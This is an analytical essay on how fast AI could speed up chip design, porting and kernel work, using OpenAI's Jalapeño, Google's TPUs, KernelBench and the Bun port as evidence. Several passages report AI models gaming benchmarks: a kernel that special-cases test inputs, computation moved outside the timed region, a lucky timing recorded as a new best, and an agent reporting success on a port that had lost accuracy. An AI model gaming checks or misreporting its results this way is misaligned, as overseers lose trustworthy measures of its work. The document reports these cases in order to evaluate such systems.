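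Anthropic noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, this method sometimes gave completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the method, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

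Anthropic removed the faulty code from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September. It then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use. Its usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often still reaches a good answer after a single wrong token. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

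Anthropic found these faults while serving finished models, where a wrong number spoils an answer. In training, a wrong number can become part of the model, and finding its cause can take days, as it did in Meta's training run on 32,000 chips. Better tests can shorten the search, and Anthropic says it has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones.

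### What a second port would avoid

Much of the work in a first port does not have to be repeated. Once a chipmaker has supplied a missing kernel or fixed its compiler, every later customer benefits. A developer can also reuse its system for recovering from failures, and its engineers remember what went wrong. Pangu Pro and ZAYA1-8B both built on earlier work, and the quick support for V4 on Ascend suggests that Huawei's software had matured since 2025.

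Other work has to be repeated for each new model. V4's unusual design required new kernels for every make of chip, including Nvidia's. Engineers also have to recheck the numerical results whenever they change the code or the compiler, as the TPU bugs show. Faults that did not appear on a smaller cluster can appear on a larger one.

Unstable chips and slow connections would still be a problem in a second port to the same chips. Software can work around some hardware faults, but removing them takes a new version of the hardware, which a chipmaker needs many months to design and produce. If Ascend's reported weaknesses explain DeepSeek's failure, most of the delay came from immature hardware and tools. I expect the software work for a second model on a mature platform from the same maker to take weeks, as Huawei's preparation for V4 did, although training is harder than inference and could take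 longer.

How far a failed port sets a developer back depends on whether it can fall back on its old chips. DeepSeek's launch reportedly slipped because it tried to train its next main model on hardware that was not ready. A developer that keeps its main work on the old chips and tests the port with a small model loses only what the new chips would have added. If it doubled its computing power with another maker's chips and needed seven months to get them working, it would continue at its old speed during those months.

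An AI that improves itself could do the same, and AI systems already write some kernels, so the software part of a port should get shorter. The AI would gain most from designing successive chips that run the same software, because otherwise it would have to do a first port for every new chip.

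## Bringing a new chip design into use: Google's TPUs and OpenAI's chip with Broadcom

A company that designs its own chip can fit the hardware to its software, but it must then wait for a factory to make the chip. Google has designed TPUs for its own data centres for more than a decade. OpenAI started work on its first chip, Jalapeño, in 2024, developed it with Broadcom, and planned to begin using it by the end of 2026. Jalapeño is for inference, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

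### From a specification to a working fleet

Architects first decide how many calculating units and how much memory the chip needs, and how data will move between them. Logic designers then describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog. This description, called RTL (register-transfer level), specifies which values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock.

Verification engineers simulate the RTL and compare the results with the specification, looking for mistakes that no software update could fix later. Physical designers turn the RTL into a layout, which sets the position of every transistor and wire, and check that signals arrive in time. The company then sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Until then, the work consists of thinking, writing code and waiting for computers to finish their checks.

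The factory builds the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Each layer goes on top of the last, so the factory can't make them all at once, and extra staff would hardly speed up a particular wafer. A customer can pay for priority, which shortens the time their wafers wait for machines. Packaging then joins the chip to its memory and to the connections that lead to the circuit board.

Engineers test the first samples for faults, speed and power use. If a fault is serious, they correct the layout and send it back to the factory. If the correction affects only the upper layers, the factory can use wafers it has kept half-finished, but a correction to the lowest layers means starting again with new wafers. Once the chip passes its tests, the factory makes it in volume, and other companies build it into racks for data centres.

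### Jalapeño's dates

In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which puts tape-out around October or November 2025. Tape-out may have been slightly later, because OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, mentioned pre-tape-out work that began in November 2025 in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. The first chips came back from the factory in May 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026).

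OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives a shorter figure of nine months "from initial design to tapeout". Infobae and Ho count those nine months from the first RTL, which leaves out the work on the architecture. Infobae also reports that it took just under 20 months to get from the initial architecture to the first chip. When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, it claimed nine months "from design to production" in the summary at the top, although only engineering samples existed.

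An earlier news report suggests that OpenAI hoped to finish sooner. TechCentral's *OpenAI readies its own silicon to challenge Nvidia* (February 2025) reported that OpenAI would finalise its first design within a few months and then send it to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Tape-out came at least eight months later, so either the schedule slipped or the sources meant that the architecture was nearly final.

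The table breaks down the schedule as finely as these dates allow, assuming that tape-out took place between October and December 2025 and that deployment starts at the very end of 2026.

| Stage | Approximate time for Jalapeño | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the team and choosing the architecture | 7 months | Thinking |
| Logic design, verification and layout | 9 months | Thinking, with long computer checks |
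| Fabrication and packaging | 5 to 7 months | Physical processing |
| Testing, revision, final software and approval for production | About 7 months | Both |
| Volume production and installation | From 2027 | Physical processing |

By 24 June 2026, engineering samples of OpenAI's chip were running one of the company's own models in the laboratory, at the speed and power planned for production. In late August OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production, which means checking that it works reliably and that the factory can make it consistently. Shan and colleagues wrote then that it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples. Tom's Hardware reports that a revised version of the chip, B0, does up to 25% more work per watt than the original.

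Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* says the chip is deployed internally but doesn't say how many are in use. OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) says substantial volume will come in 2027.

The larger sites are even less certain. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was negotiating to install about 300 MW of Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy. According to CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, SB Energy was still discussing loans to build out the site, and Reuters could not verify the report. The 300 MW would be only 3% of the 10 GW that OpenAI and Broadcom planned to install by the end of 2029, according to HackerNoon's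 *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips*.

In the meantime, OpenAI intends to buy Google's TPUs, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out*.

### Writing the software before the chip exists

Once the architects have settled the chip's instructions, engineers can write a simulator that imitates the chip on ordinary computers. They can use it to fix many bugs in the compiler and kernels before the first sample chip arrives. Google has an advantage because its compiler, XLA, already supports earlier TPUs. For a new generation, engineers need to change the part of XLA that produces the chip's instructions, but researchers can keep most of their own code.

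Simulation is slow, however. Engineers can speed it up with an emulator, a machine whose circuits they configure to behave like the new chip. Suppose an emulator runs at a million clock cycles per second and the finished chip at a billion. One second of the chip's work then takes almost 17 minutes to emulate, and one day's work takes nearly three years. That is fast enough to check a kernel but far too slow to test a long training run on thousands of chips. Overheating, unreliable connections and other physical faults appear only on real hardware.

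Designing the models alongside the chip saves work too. Suppose a chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 128 by 128. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers fills exactly 32 × 32 = 1,024 blocks. A 4,100 by 4,100 table needs 33 × 33 = 1,089, about 6% more, and the extra blocks are mostly empty. A researcher who knows the block size in advance will choose 4,096. The chip's architects can likewise design for the operations future models will need most, but they have to predict these about two years before the chip is in use.

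OpenAI's experience with Jalapeño suggests that writing software early helps put a new chip to use sooner. It ran a complete language model in the laboratory no more than eight weeks after the first chips arrived, so OpenAI must have written much of the software beforehand. Three open-weight models that were not part of the original production plan took up to two months to reach high performance, even with AI writing code.

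Infobae reports that in one test, OpenAI's models raised the performance of an attention kernel on Jalapeño from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. FlashAttention, by comparison, took more than a year to become fast on Nvidia's Hopper chips. The comparison favors Jalapeño, because the figure comes from a single test and from OpenAI itself, and the limit in that test may depend on memory speed instead of arithmetic. Still, the result is good evidence that missing kernels need not delay a new chip for long if its designers also program it.

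OpenAI supplied all the numbers on the whole chip's speed, so this evidence is not fully independent. Shan and colleagues did watch some of the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory. They also think Nvidia's Rubin would be a fairer comparison than Blackwell, because Rubin uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and was already shipping.

### The gaps between TPU generations

Google announced its second TPU in 2017, the third in 2018, the fourth in 2021, the fifth in 2023, the sixth in 2024 and the seventh, Ironwood, in 2025. The average gap was about 19 months, a little less than the two years per generation given in 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”* (2026), a Chinese news article.

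These gaps don't measure how long a TPU takes to develop, because a company can work on several generations at once. In August 2026 OpenAI had not yet deployed Jalapeño, but it was already well into developing its second chip and had begun work on a third. If each chip takes 30 months to develop and a new one appears every 12, two or three are in development at any time, and each design is more than two years old when it reaches customers.

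### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

AlphaChip is Google's learned method for one part of chip layout. A chip contains some large blocks, mostly memory, and millions of much smaller circuits. AlphaChip places the large blocks on a grid one at a time, and other software then places the small circuits around them. A neural network chooses each position. At the end, the program scores the layout:

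reward = −(wire length + *a* × congestion + *b* × density)

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, density measures how crowded the circuits are, and *a* and *b* set how much each counts. The program estimates wire length quickly by drawing the smallest rectangle around all the points a wire must connect and adding its width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. The network tries many layouts and learns which choices lead to a higher reward, a method called reinforcement learning.

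Google's researchers published their chip design method, AlphaChip, in *Nature* in 2021. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) describes it as orders of magnitude faster than human designers and says Google later used it for three generations of TPU.

Other chip-design researchers doubted that Google's method was better than existing ones. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it as closely as they could and compared it with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and, as it runs, accepts harmful changes less and less often. The older methods often did as well or better. Igor Markov argued that Google had not released enough data and code for anyone to confirm the published results.

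AlphaChip's developers replied that the San Diego group had not tested their method properly, because it had used far less computing power than the original work and had not first trained the network on other chips, a step the developers consider essential. They also pointed to the TPUs that Google had made with AlphaChip's layouts. Those TPUs are good evidence that the layouts work, since Google would be unlikely to risk a generation of chips on bad ones, but weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the best alternative. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Google's designs because they are confidential.

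Who is right matters little for the speed of an intelligence explosion. The nine months before Jalapeño's tape-out included logic design and verification as well as layout. Even if layout took all nine, it would be only 30% of the 30 months from the start of the project to the planned deployment. If it took a third of them, which is a guess, its share would be 10%. AlphaChip does only part of the layout, so even if it worked instantly, it would save less time than layout takes. It may help more by improving the chip than by saving time.

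### Language models as chip designers

AI had a wider role in designing Jalapeño. Ho told Tom's Hardware that going from the first RTL to tape-out used to take 18 months to two years, often with parts of an older design to build on. OpenAI's team, which averaged fewer than 100 people, started from scratch and took nine months.

OpenAI's engineers used XLS, a tool that began at Google and lets them describe some circuits in something close to an ordinary programming language, then convert them to Verilog. Language models are good at this kind of code, so they could propose changes for the engineers to test. The models also improved during the project. By the end, according to Infobae, OpenAI was using forerunners of GPT-6 Astra that could work directly in Verilog and almost operate some of the design tools by themselves.

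AI should not get all the credit for the nine to 15 months saved. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between its own hardware and software teams. The project also made cautious choices. For example, it paired Jalapeño with an established AMD processor because Ho wanted to reduce risk and finish the design quickly. Nobody can measure AI's contribution directly, because no team designed the same chip without it.

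The gains in the circuits themselves are easier to measure. IT之家's *OpenAI 发布芯片设计最新成果* summarises OpenAI's November 2026 account of its models' chip-design work. The models' changes reduced the area of the basic circuits by an estimated 13% in Jalapeño's vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, and by 10% in its matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI says the improvements were confirmed in the finished chips. Smaller circuits leave room for more of them, so these results raise the chip's performance, but they don't necessarily mean it is delivered sooner.

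OpenAI says its work with AMD compressed about a year of progress into less than five months. Its models improved parts of AMD's next flagship GPU by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacturing, so it evidently trusts them. However, the year is the companies' estimate of how long the same progress would have taken without AI, and the models improved existing circuits rather than designing a whole chip.

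In another test, OpenAI asked several models to speed up two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on PicoRV32 with a similar amount of computing. The models did even better when they designed a processor from a written specification, but they may have left out features, such as performance counters, that added little to their score. A commercial chip would need those features, and the test did not fully check the physical layout.

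Other plans are at an earlier stage. OpenAI and Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, plan to train a model to use Synopsys's tools as a professional designer would. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, have founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to speed up the chip technology loop by automating chip design, so that AI and the chips it runs on can improve each other more quickly.

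### If all the design work took no time

Suppose an AI could do everything before tape-out instantly and without mistakes. Jalapeño's schedule shows how much waiting would remain.

| Assumption | Time from start to first deployment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's actual schedule, if deployment starts at the end of 2026 | About 30 months |
| All work before tape-out takes no time | 12 to 14 months |
| Testing, revision and software take no time either | 5 to 7 months, plus installation |

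Instant design would therefore make the whole process a little more than twice as fast. The bottom row is too optimistic, because some tests involve running chips hot for weeks to see whether they fail early, and intelligence can't replace that time. A developer in a hurry could run these tests while using the first chips, and accept that some would break. It could also prepare the building and the racks while the factory made the chips. Seven or eight months therefore seems possible for a small number of chips, if the first version is good enough to use.

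Forethought gives the chip technology loop two waits, the months needed to bring new technology into factories and the "many months" needed to print chips. Jalapeño largely avoided the first. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, TSMC makes it on its 3-nanometre process, which the factory was already running for other customers. Jalapeño's 12 to 14 months therefore fall almost entirely within the second wait, and they end with a limited number of systems rather than a large stock. A chip that needed a new manufacturing process would take longer. Forethought's estimate looks about right for a new design on an existing process, and perhaps a little short for one that also needs new factory equipment.

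Even if chip generations overlapped, this wait would remain in the loop. Suppose a company introduces a chip every year, and each takes 12 to 14 months from tape-out to first use. When one generation comes into use, the next generation's design is already at the factory, and an AI running on the new chips can no longer change it. The earliest regular generation this AI could help design would arrive two years after the one it runs on. If the AI instead designed a chip immediately, outside the yearly schedule, that chip would still take more than a year to come into use, unless the AI could also shorten the testing.

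## When AI does the adapting: kernels, training code and large ports

Once a chip exists, much of the remaining work is software, and AI systems already do some of it. Premise 3 of the argument for a hardware limit is that greater intelligence cannot shorten the wait by much. Since 2025, researchers and companies have measured how well AI writes kernels, moves code between chips and speeds up training programs, so we can test the premise for software.

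### How an automated kernel writer works

An automated kernel writer combines a language model with software that tests the model's code. Google's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, applies the same method to many kinds of program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), an engineer supplies instructions, a program to start from, and an evaluator that gives each new program a score. The system then repeats five steps:

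1. It takes earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new code.
4. The evaluator runs the result, checks that it is correct and scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database.

To score a kernel, the evaluator runs it on the same inputs as a trusted reference, compares the two outputs and measures how long the kernel takes. The outputs only have to agree within a small tolerance, because correct kernels can round differently. AlphaEvolve also keeps some programs that differ from the top-scoring ones in length or complexity, since a slower design may become the fastest after further changes.

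AI writes kernels much better with feedback. *NKI-Agent* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on kernels for Amazon's Trainium chip. The model passed 6% of the tasks in a single attempt without tools, and 77.3% with a specially written prompt and the chance to compile, test and correct its code.

The loop improves whatever the evaluator measures, so a gap in the test can lead to kernels that score well and are useless.

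### KernelBench and its flawed speed-ups

The best-known test of this ability comes from Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*. It contains 250 tasks, each of which gives a model a program in PyTorch and asks for a faster replacement. Its main measure is

fast_*p* = share of kernels that are correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch

With *p* = 1, any correct kernel that beats PyTorch counts.

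In July 2026, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models. GPT-5.5 did best. Measured the usual way, its kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. After two corrections, they were only 0.88 times as fast, which means they took about 14% longer to run.

One correction was to the baseline, because KernelBench had timed PyTorch without TF32. In this mode, which a user can switch on with one line of code, Nvidia's matrix units do the multiplication much faster and slightly less precisely. Without it in the baseline, a kernel that merely used the matrix units looked like a large improvement. On tasks that chain several operations together, correcting the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's result from 1.67 to 0.88.

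The other correction was to vary the test inputs, which had all been between 0 and 1. One task is to write a kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the correct output for these inputs was the input itself. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test input and returned that input unchanged, which passed the test with a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

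| GPT-5.5 after both corrections | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Average speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 99% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 99% | 65% | 0.85 |
| Complete networks | 96% | 32% | 0.92 |

Kernels with an average below 1 can still be useful, because a developer can use the AI's kernel where it is faster and keep PyTorch's everywhere else. The models also got no feedback, although they had five attempts at each task. Their kernels were compared with libraries that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for years. A new chip has no such libraries, so even a mediocre kernel can help there. However, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch, which matters when a model barely fits on the chip.

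Companies have run into flawed tests too. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had to retract results in 2025 because its kernels exploited a flaw in the test. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model's tests, Anthropic reports that the model once moved the computation outside the timed part of a program, so the measured time covered little more than looking up the answer. Anthropic excluded that result. In another case, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimising, most of them repeats of identical code. It recorded a lucky 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the typical time was about 7.58 microseconds.

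Averages can mislead even when every kernel is genuine. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists the system KernelBlaster with an arithmetic mean speed-up of 10.2 on KernelBench and a geometric mean of 2.6. A gap like this appears when a few kernels improve far more than the rest. For instance, if three kernels stay the same and a fourth becomes 37 times as fast, the arithmetic mean is 10 and the geometric mean is about 2.5.

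A faster kernel also speeds up only its own part of a program. *GPU Kernel Optimization Beyond Full Builds* (2025) used a language model to improve kernels from three large scientific programs on a non-Nvidia chip. The kernels ran 1.78 times as fast on average when tested alone, but the speedup fell to 1.25 times when they were integrated into the full programs. In one program, it fell from 2.48 to 1.13 times.

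### Meta's KernelEvolve

The best evidence that AI shortens kernel work inside a company comes from Meta, which chooses advertisements with hundreds of models that run on Nvidia, AMD and its own MTIA chips. In *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one platform. New hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes much of that work obsolete.

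Some of these kernels do little computing but are still essential. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data. If the chip lacks a kernel for one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate machines or postpone using the chip for that model. In one case, using separate machines raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the limit of about 100.

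KernelEvolve searches for kernels in much the same way as AlphaEvolve, but it also has a store of facts about each chip. The store matters most for MTIA, Meta's private chip design, because language models learned little or nothing about it in training. Meta tested the system on 160 standard PyTorch operations on three platforms. It reports that all 480 combinations gave correct results and that development time fell from weeks to hours.

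One engineer would need 18 to 74 years to write 480 kernels at two to eight weeks each. That exaggerates the time saved, because many standard operations are simple and an expert would write them quickly. Meta's 17-times speed-up is also its best result, and it is relative to PyTorch rather than to an expert's kernel. All these figures come from Meta itself. Still, I think a large time saving on routine kernels is likely, because Meta uses the system on models that serve customers, where slow or wrong kernels would cost it money.

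### Chips with little documentation

Language models can learn to program Nvidia's chips from a great deal of public code, but there is much less for other makers' chips. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) tested models on turning PyTorch operations into HIP, AMD's counterpart to the CUDA language. GPT-5's code compiled in 75.5% of cases but was correct in only 24.0%. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, was correct in 34.0% after training on AMD kernels, so part of GPT-5's difficulty was a lack of examples.

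GPT-5 did much better when it started from a working HIP kernel and only had to improve it: 87% of its results were correct. This favours developers who move to the next chip from the same maker, since they already have kernels to start from. On the hardest tasks in a related test, no model produced a correct kernel. But GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

Writing kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips is harder for AI models. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) reports that models almost never write a correct Ascend kernel in one attempt, and attributes this to an unfamiliar programming interface, strict hardware limits and scarce training data. Many of the kernels compile but give slightly wrong numbers, so the paper's system repairs them instead of starting again.

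Nobody can yet say precisely how much AI speeds up kernel work on Ascend. In July, *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) reported that Ascend still lacked a shared benchmark for AI-written kernels, and proposed one. *AscendGYM* (2026) followed in November with 48 kernels and test data from real training and inference jobs. It scores the resources used to find a kernel as well as the kernel's speed.

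Google's TPUs have more mature tools. *JAXBench* (2026) consists of 50 TPU tasks and uses experts' hand-tuned kernels for comparison, a harder standard than ordinary PyTorch. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *MaxKernel* that their system matches the experts on this test. Because they tested their own system, an independent replication would be useful.

Human knowledge can fill some of the gaps. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) used an agent, modified to include constraints from human experts, to optimise a Trainium kernel. Without such help, a model may fabricate details. When a user asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on transferring GPU optimisations to another kind of chip, it made four factual errors, and a requested "triple-check" then found more, including a function that doesn't exist.

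In an intelligence explosion, a chip that an AI had just designed would have no public documentation, but its designers would know how it worked and could document it. KernelEvolve's results on MTIA suggest that giving the model a good description while it works can replace much of the missing training data.

### Ten projects moved from Nvidia to Google

A port involves much more than kernels. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) report the most useful test of a complete port in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*. They collected 148 PyTorch research projects and chose ten at random from those that looked feasible. They then used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, to move each one from an Nvidia GPU to a Google TPU. Claude Code is a coding agent, so it can edit files, run programs and respond to the results.

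The agent ran the original program on the GPU to get a reference result. It then tried the unchanged program on the TPU, fixed what failed and tried again. If the program did not run within ten attempts or three hours, the agent had to stop. Sun and colleagues checked whether each port really used the TPU, how closely its numbers matched the GPU's and whether the project's main finding still held.

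Eight of the ten ports met that last standard, with an average of 2.4 human interventions each. The agent cost between $2 and $23 per project. Of its 70 attempts to run the programs, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. The most common cause was inefficient execution. For example, the TPU's compiler may recompile a program whenever the size of its data changes, so the program gives the right answer but runs very slowly.

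One port went wrong only because it used four chips. During training, the program averages the corrections that the chips calculate, called gradients. To keep training stable, it also clips them, which means shrinking any that are too large. The order of these steps matters. Suppose the limit is 1 and four chips calculate corrections of 4, 0, 0 and 0:

average, then clip: (4 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, which is within the limit

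clip, then average: (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25

In this example the model learns only a quarter as much from the step. In the real port, an old library clipped before averaging. The program finished without an error and the agent reported success, but accuracy had fallen from 86.53% to 84.89%, which was lower than that of the simpler method the original researchers had set out to beat. A test on a single chip could not have found the mistake, because with one chip there is nothing to average.

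Four chips is far fewer than the thousands in a large training run, and every project had to include an experiment that fitted on one chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. The test therefore provides little evidence about faults that appear only on large clusters, such as the overloaded connection queues that Meta found beyond 64,000 chips. It also didn't measure how long people would have needed for the same ports.

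Sun and colleagues cite Google's use of several cooperating agents to move production models from one software framework, TensorFlow, to another, JAX. Google found this 6.4 to 8 times as fast as doing the work by hand. Changing frameworks does not require adapting to unfamiliar hardware, which is often the hardest part of a port.

Some ports also make training faster or cheaper right away. In a separate trial with newer Google software, one project trained 1.86 times as fast on the TPU as on the GPU and cost 25% less. Across the projects that finished, a TPU run cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much as a GPU run, so a successful port doesn't always lower the cost.

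### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a test that the company repeats with every new model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The system card also gives 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Opus 4.6, two models in between.

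Porting also involves making correct code faster, and the task uses the same loop of rewriting, running and timing. All the models started from the same program, so comparing their results gives good evidence that models have improved at this kind of work.

But the result of 52 says little about how much faster a real training run could become. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Meta trained Llama 3 at about 41% utilisation. Even perfect code that did the same calculations on the same chips could have made that run at most

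1 / 0.41 ≈ 2.4 times as fast

A larger gain would need fewer calculations, or calculations that each take less compute. The task also involves a single small program with a fixed goal, so it doesn't test whether a model can get thousands of unfamiliar chips to work together.

The result also doesn't mean that Claude works 13 times as fast as the person who reached a fourfold speed-up, because later improvements take far more effort than early ones. On a separate kernel task, Anthropic equates a speed-up of 200 times with eight hours of human work and one of 300 times with 40 hours. Mythos Preview reached 399 times on that task, which by this measure equals more than 40 hours of human work.

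Anthropic describes one case closer to the problems of running a large cluster. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days, which is 8 to 12 times as fast, assuming eight-hour working days. But this is a single case chosen by the company that sells Claude, and a wrong setting is easier to find than a chip that occasionally produces wrong results.

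### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

The largest port that an AI has publicly carried out involved no new hardware. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, and the move took 11 days.

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, first talked with Claude for about three hours, and Claude wrote a guide for translating common patterns. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning. The translated code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies worked through in parallel. Once the full test suite could run,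 the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, so the port took roughly one thirty-third of the time. Nobody has tested this by doing the port by hand, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. But there is outside evidence that the port works. Willison (2026), a software developer, found that his copy of Claude Code contained a newer version of Bun than the latest public release, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code already used the Rust version.

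The port also introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also performed a necessary step. Rust removes such checks from the finished product to save time, so the step was removed too. The program had worked correctly in the version developers use for testing, which keeps these checks.

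Bun had an unusually good test suite, with more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from both the old and new versions, so they worked on both. Willison considers this crucial to the port. Few AI research projects have anything similar. Of the 148 projects that Sun and colleagues collected, only seven included tests by their authors.

AI software is also harder to test because chips from different makers round numbers differently, so a test has no single right answer to check against. A developer can compare a ported training program with a run on the old chips, but repeating a large run just to check the port would be expensive, and a run larger than any before it has no earlier equivalent to compare with.

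### Waiting for the machine

Faster programming does not make the tests themselves run faster. Each round of improvement takes

time = writing + compiling + testing

Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to change a kernel and one minute to compile and test it. An AI that writes ten times as fast cuts each attempt from 11 minutes to two. Now suppose a fault appears only after a large cluster has run for ten hours, and the engineer needs two hours to write each possible fix. The same AI cuts each attempt from 12 hours to 10.2, a reduction of 15%.

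Parallel work widens the gap in speed between kernel development and whole-cluster testing. A developer with 1,000 new chips can try hundreds of kernels at once, but can run only one whole-cluster test at a time because each test uses every chip.

Even Bun's port, which needed no special chips, ran into such limits. One slow search command could stop the computer from reading or writing files for minutes, and the machine crashed several times after running out of disk space.

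Human review can also cause delays. Anthropic says it became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. A developer in a hurry could review less, but would risk missing errors like the one in the port that lost accuracy on four chips. The agent had reported success, and only an independent check found the error.

### Which parts of the lag have shrunk

| Step | Best evidence so far | Judgement |
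|---|---|---|
| Writing missing kernels | Weeks to hours at Meta; about 40 hours for an attention kernel on OpenAI's Jalapeño | Much shorter, by the companies' own figures |
| Improving kernels on a mature chip | Matches experts on 50 TPU tasks; often slower than PyTorch in single attempts on Nvidia | AI can do much of it, but less remains to gain |
| Moving a small training project to another maker's chip | Eight of ten succeed for a few dollars each, with some human help | Probably shorter, but without a human comparison |
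| Finding software faults on a large cluster | Two hours instead of two to three days in one case | Promising, but one example |
| Getting a large training run stable on an unfamiliar chip | No known comparison with and without AI | Unmeasured |
| Full-scale test runs | Each test still takes the same machine time | Little change |
| Installing, cabling and replacing hardware | No evidence of a saving from these systems | No measured change |

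Premise 3 is therefore wrong about kernels. A developer whose AI can write a fast kernel in days would avoid most of the 14 to 18 months that H100 users waited for FlashAttention-3. The premise may still be right about the rest of a difficult port, since better kernels alone would not have fixed the problems DeepSeek reportedly had on Ascend.

A company could settle much of this by publishing when the chips for its next large port were delivered, when a stable training run began, and how much of the work AI did. DeepSeek's planned training of V5 on Ascend would be a good case. If a developer with strong coding agents still needs six months, the hardware and the full-scale tests account for most of the delay. If it needs six weeks, programming probably caused much of the delay in earlier ports.

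## Improving AI on chips that are already running

Yudkowsky objected to the hardware bound, arguing that an AI could improve its code without waiting for new chips. Since 2025, economists and forecasters have tried to estimate how far software improvements alone could go.

### From one training run to millions of copies

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the developer can run many copies at once on the same chips. The building, the network and most of the kernels are already in place, and a developer with customers already has software for serving a model, so the integration lag is close to zero.

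Suppose a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips averaged

5 × 10²⁶ / 8.64 million ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. With a trillion such parameters, that is 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so the same chips could produce

5.8 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 29 million tokens per second

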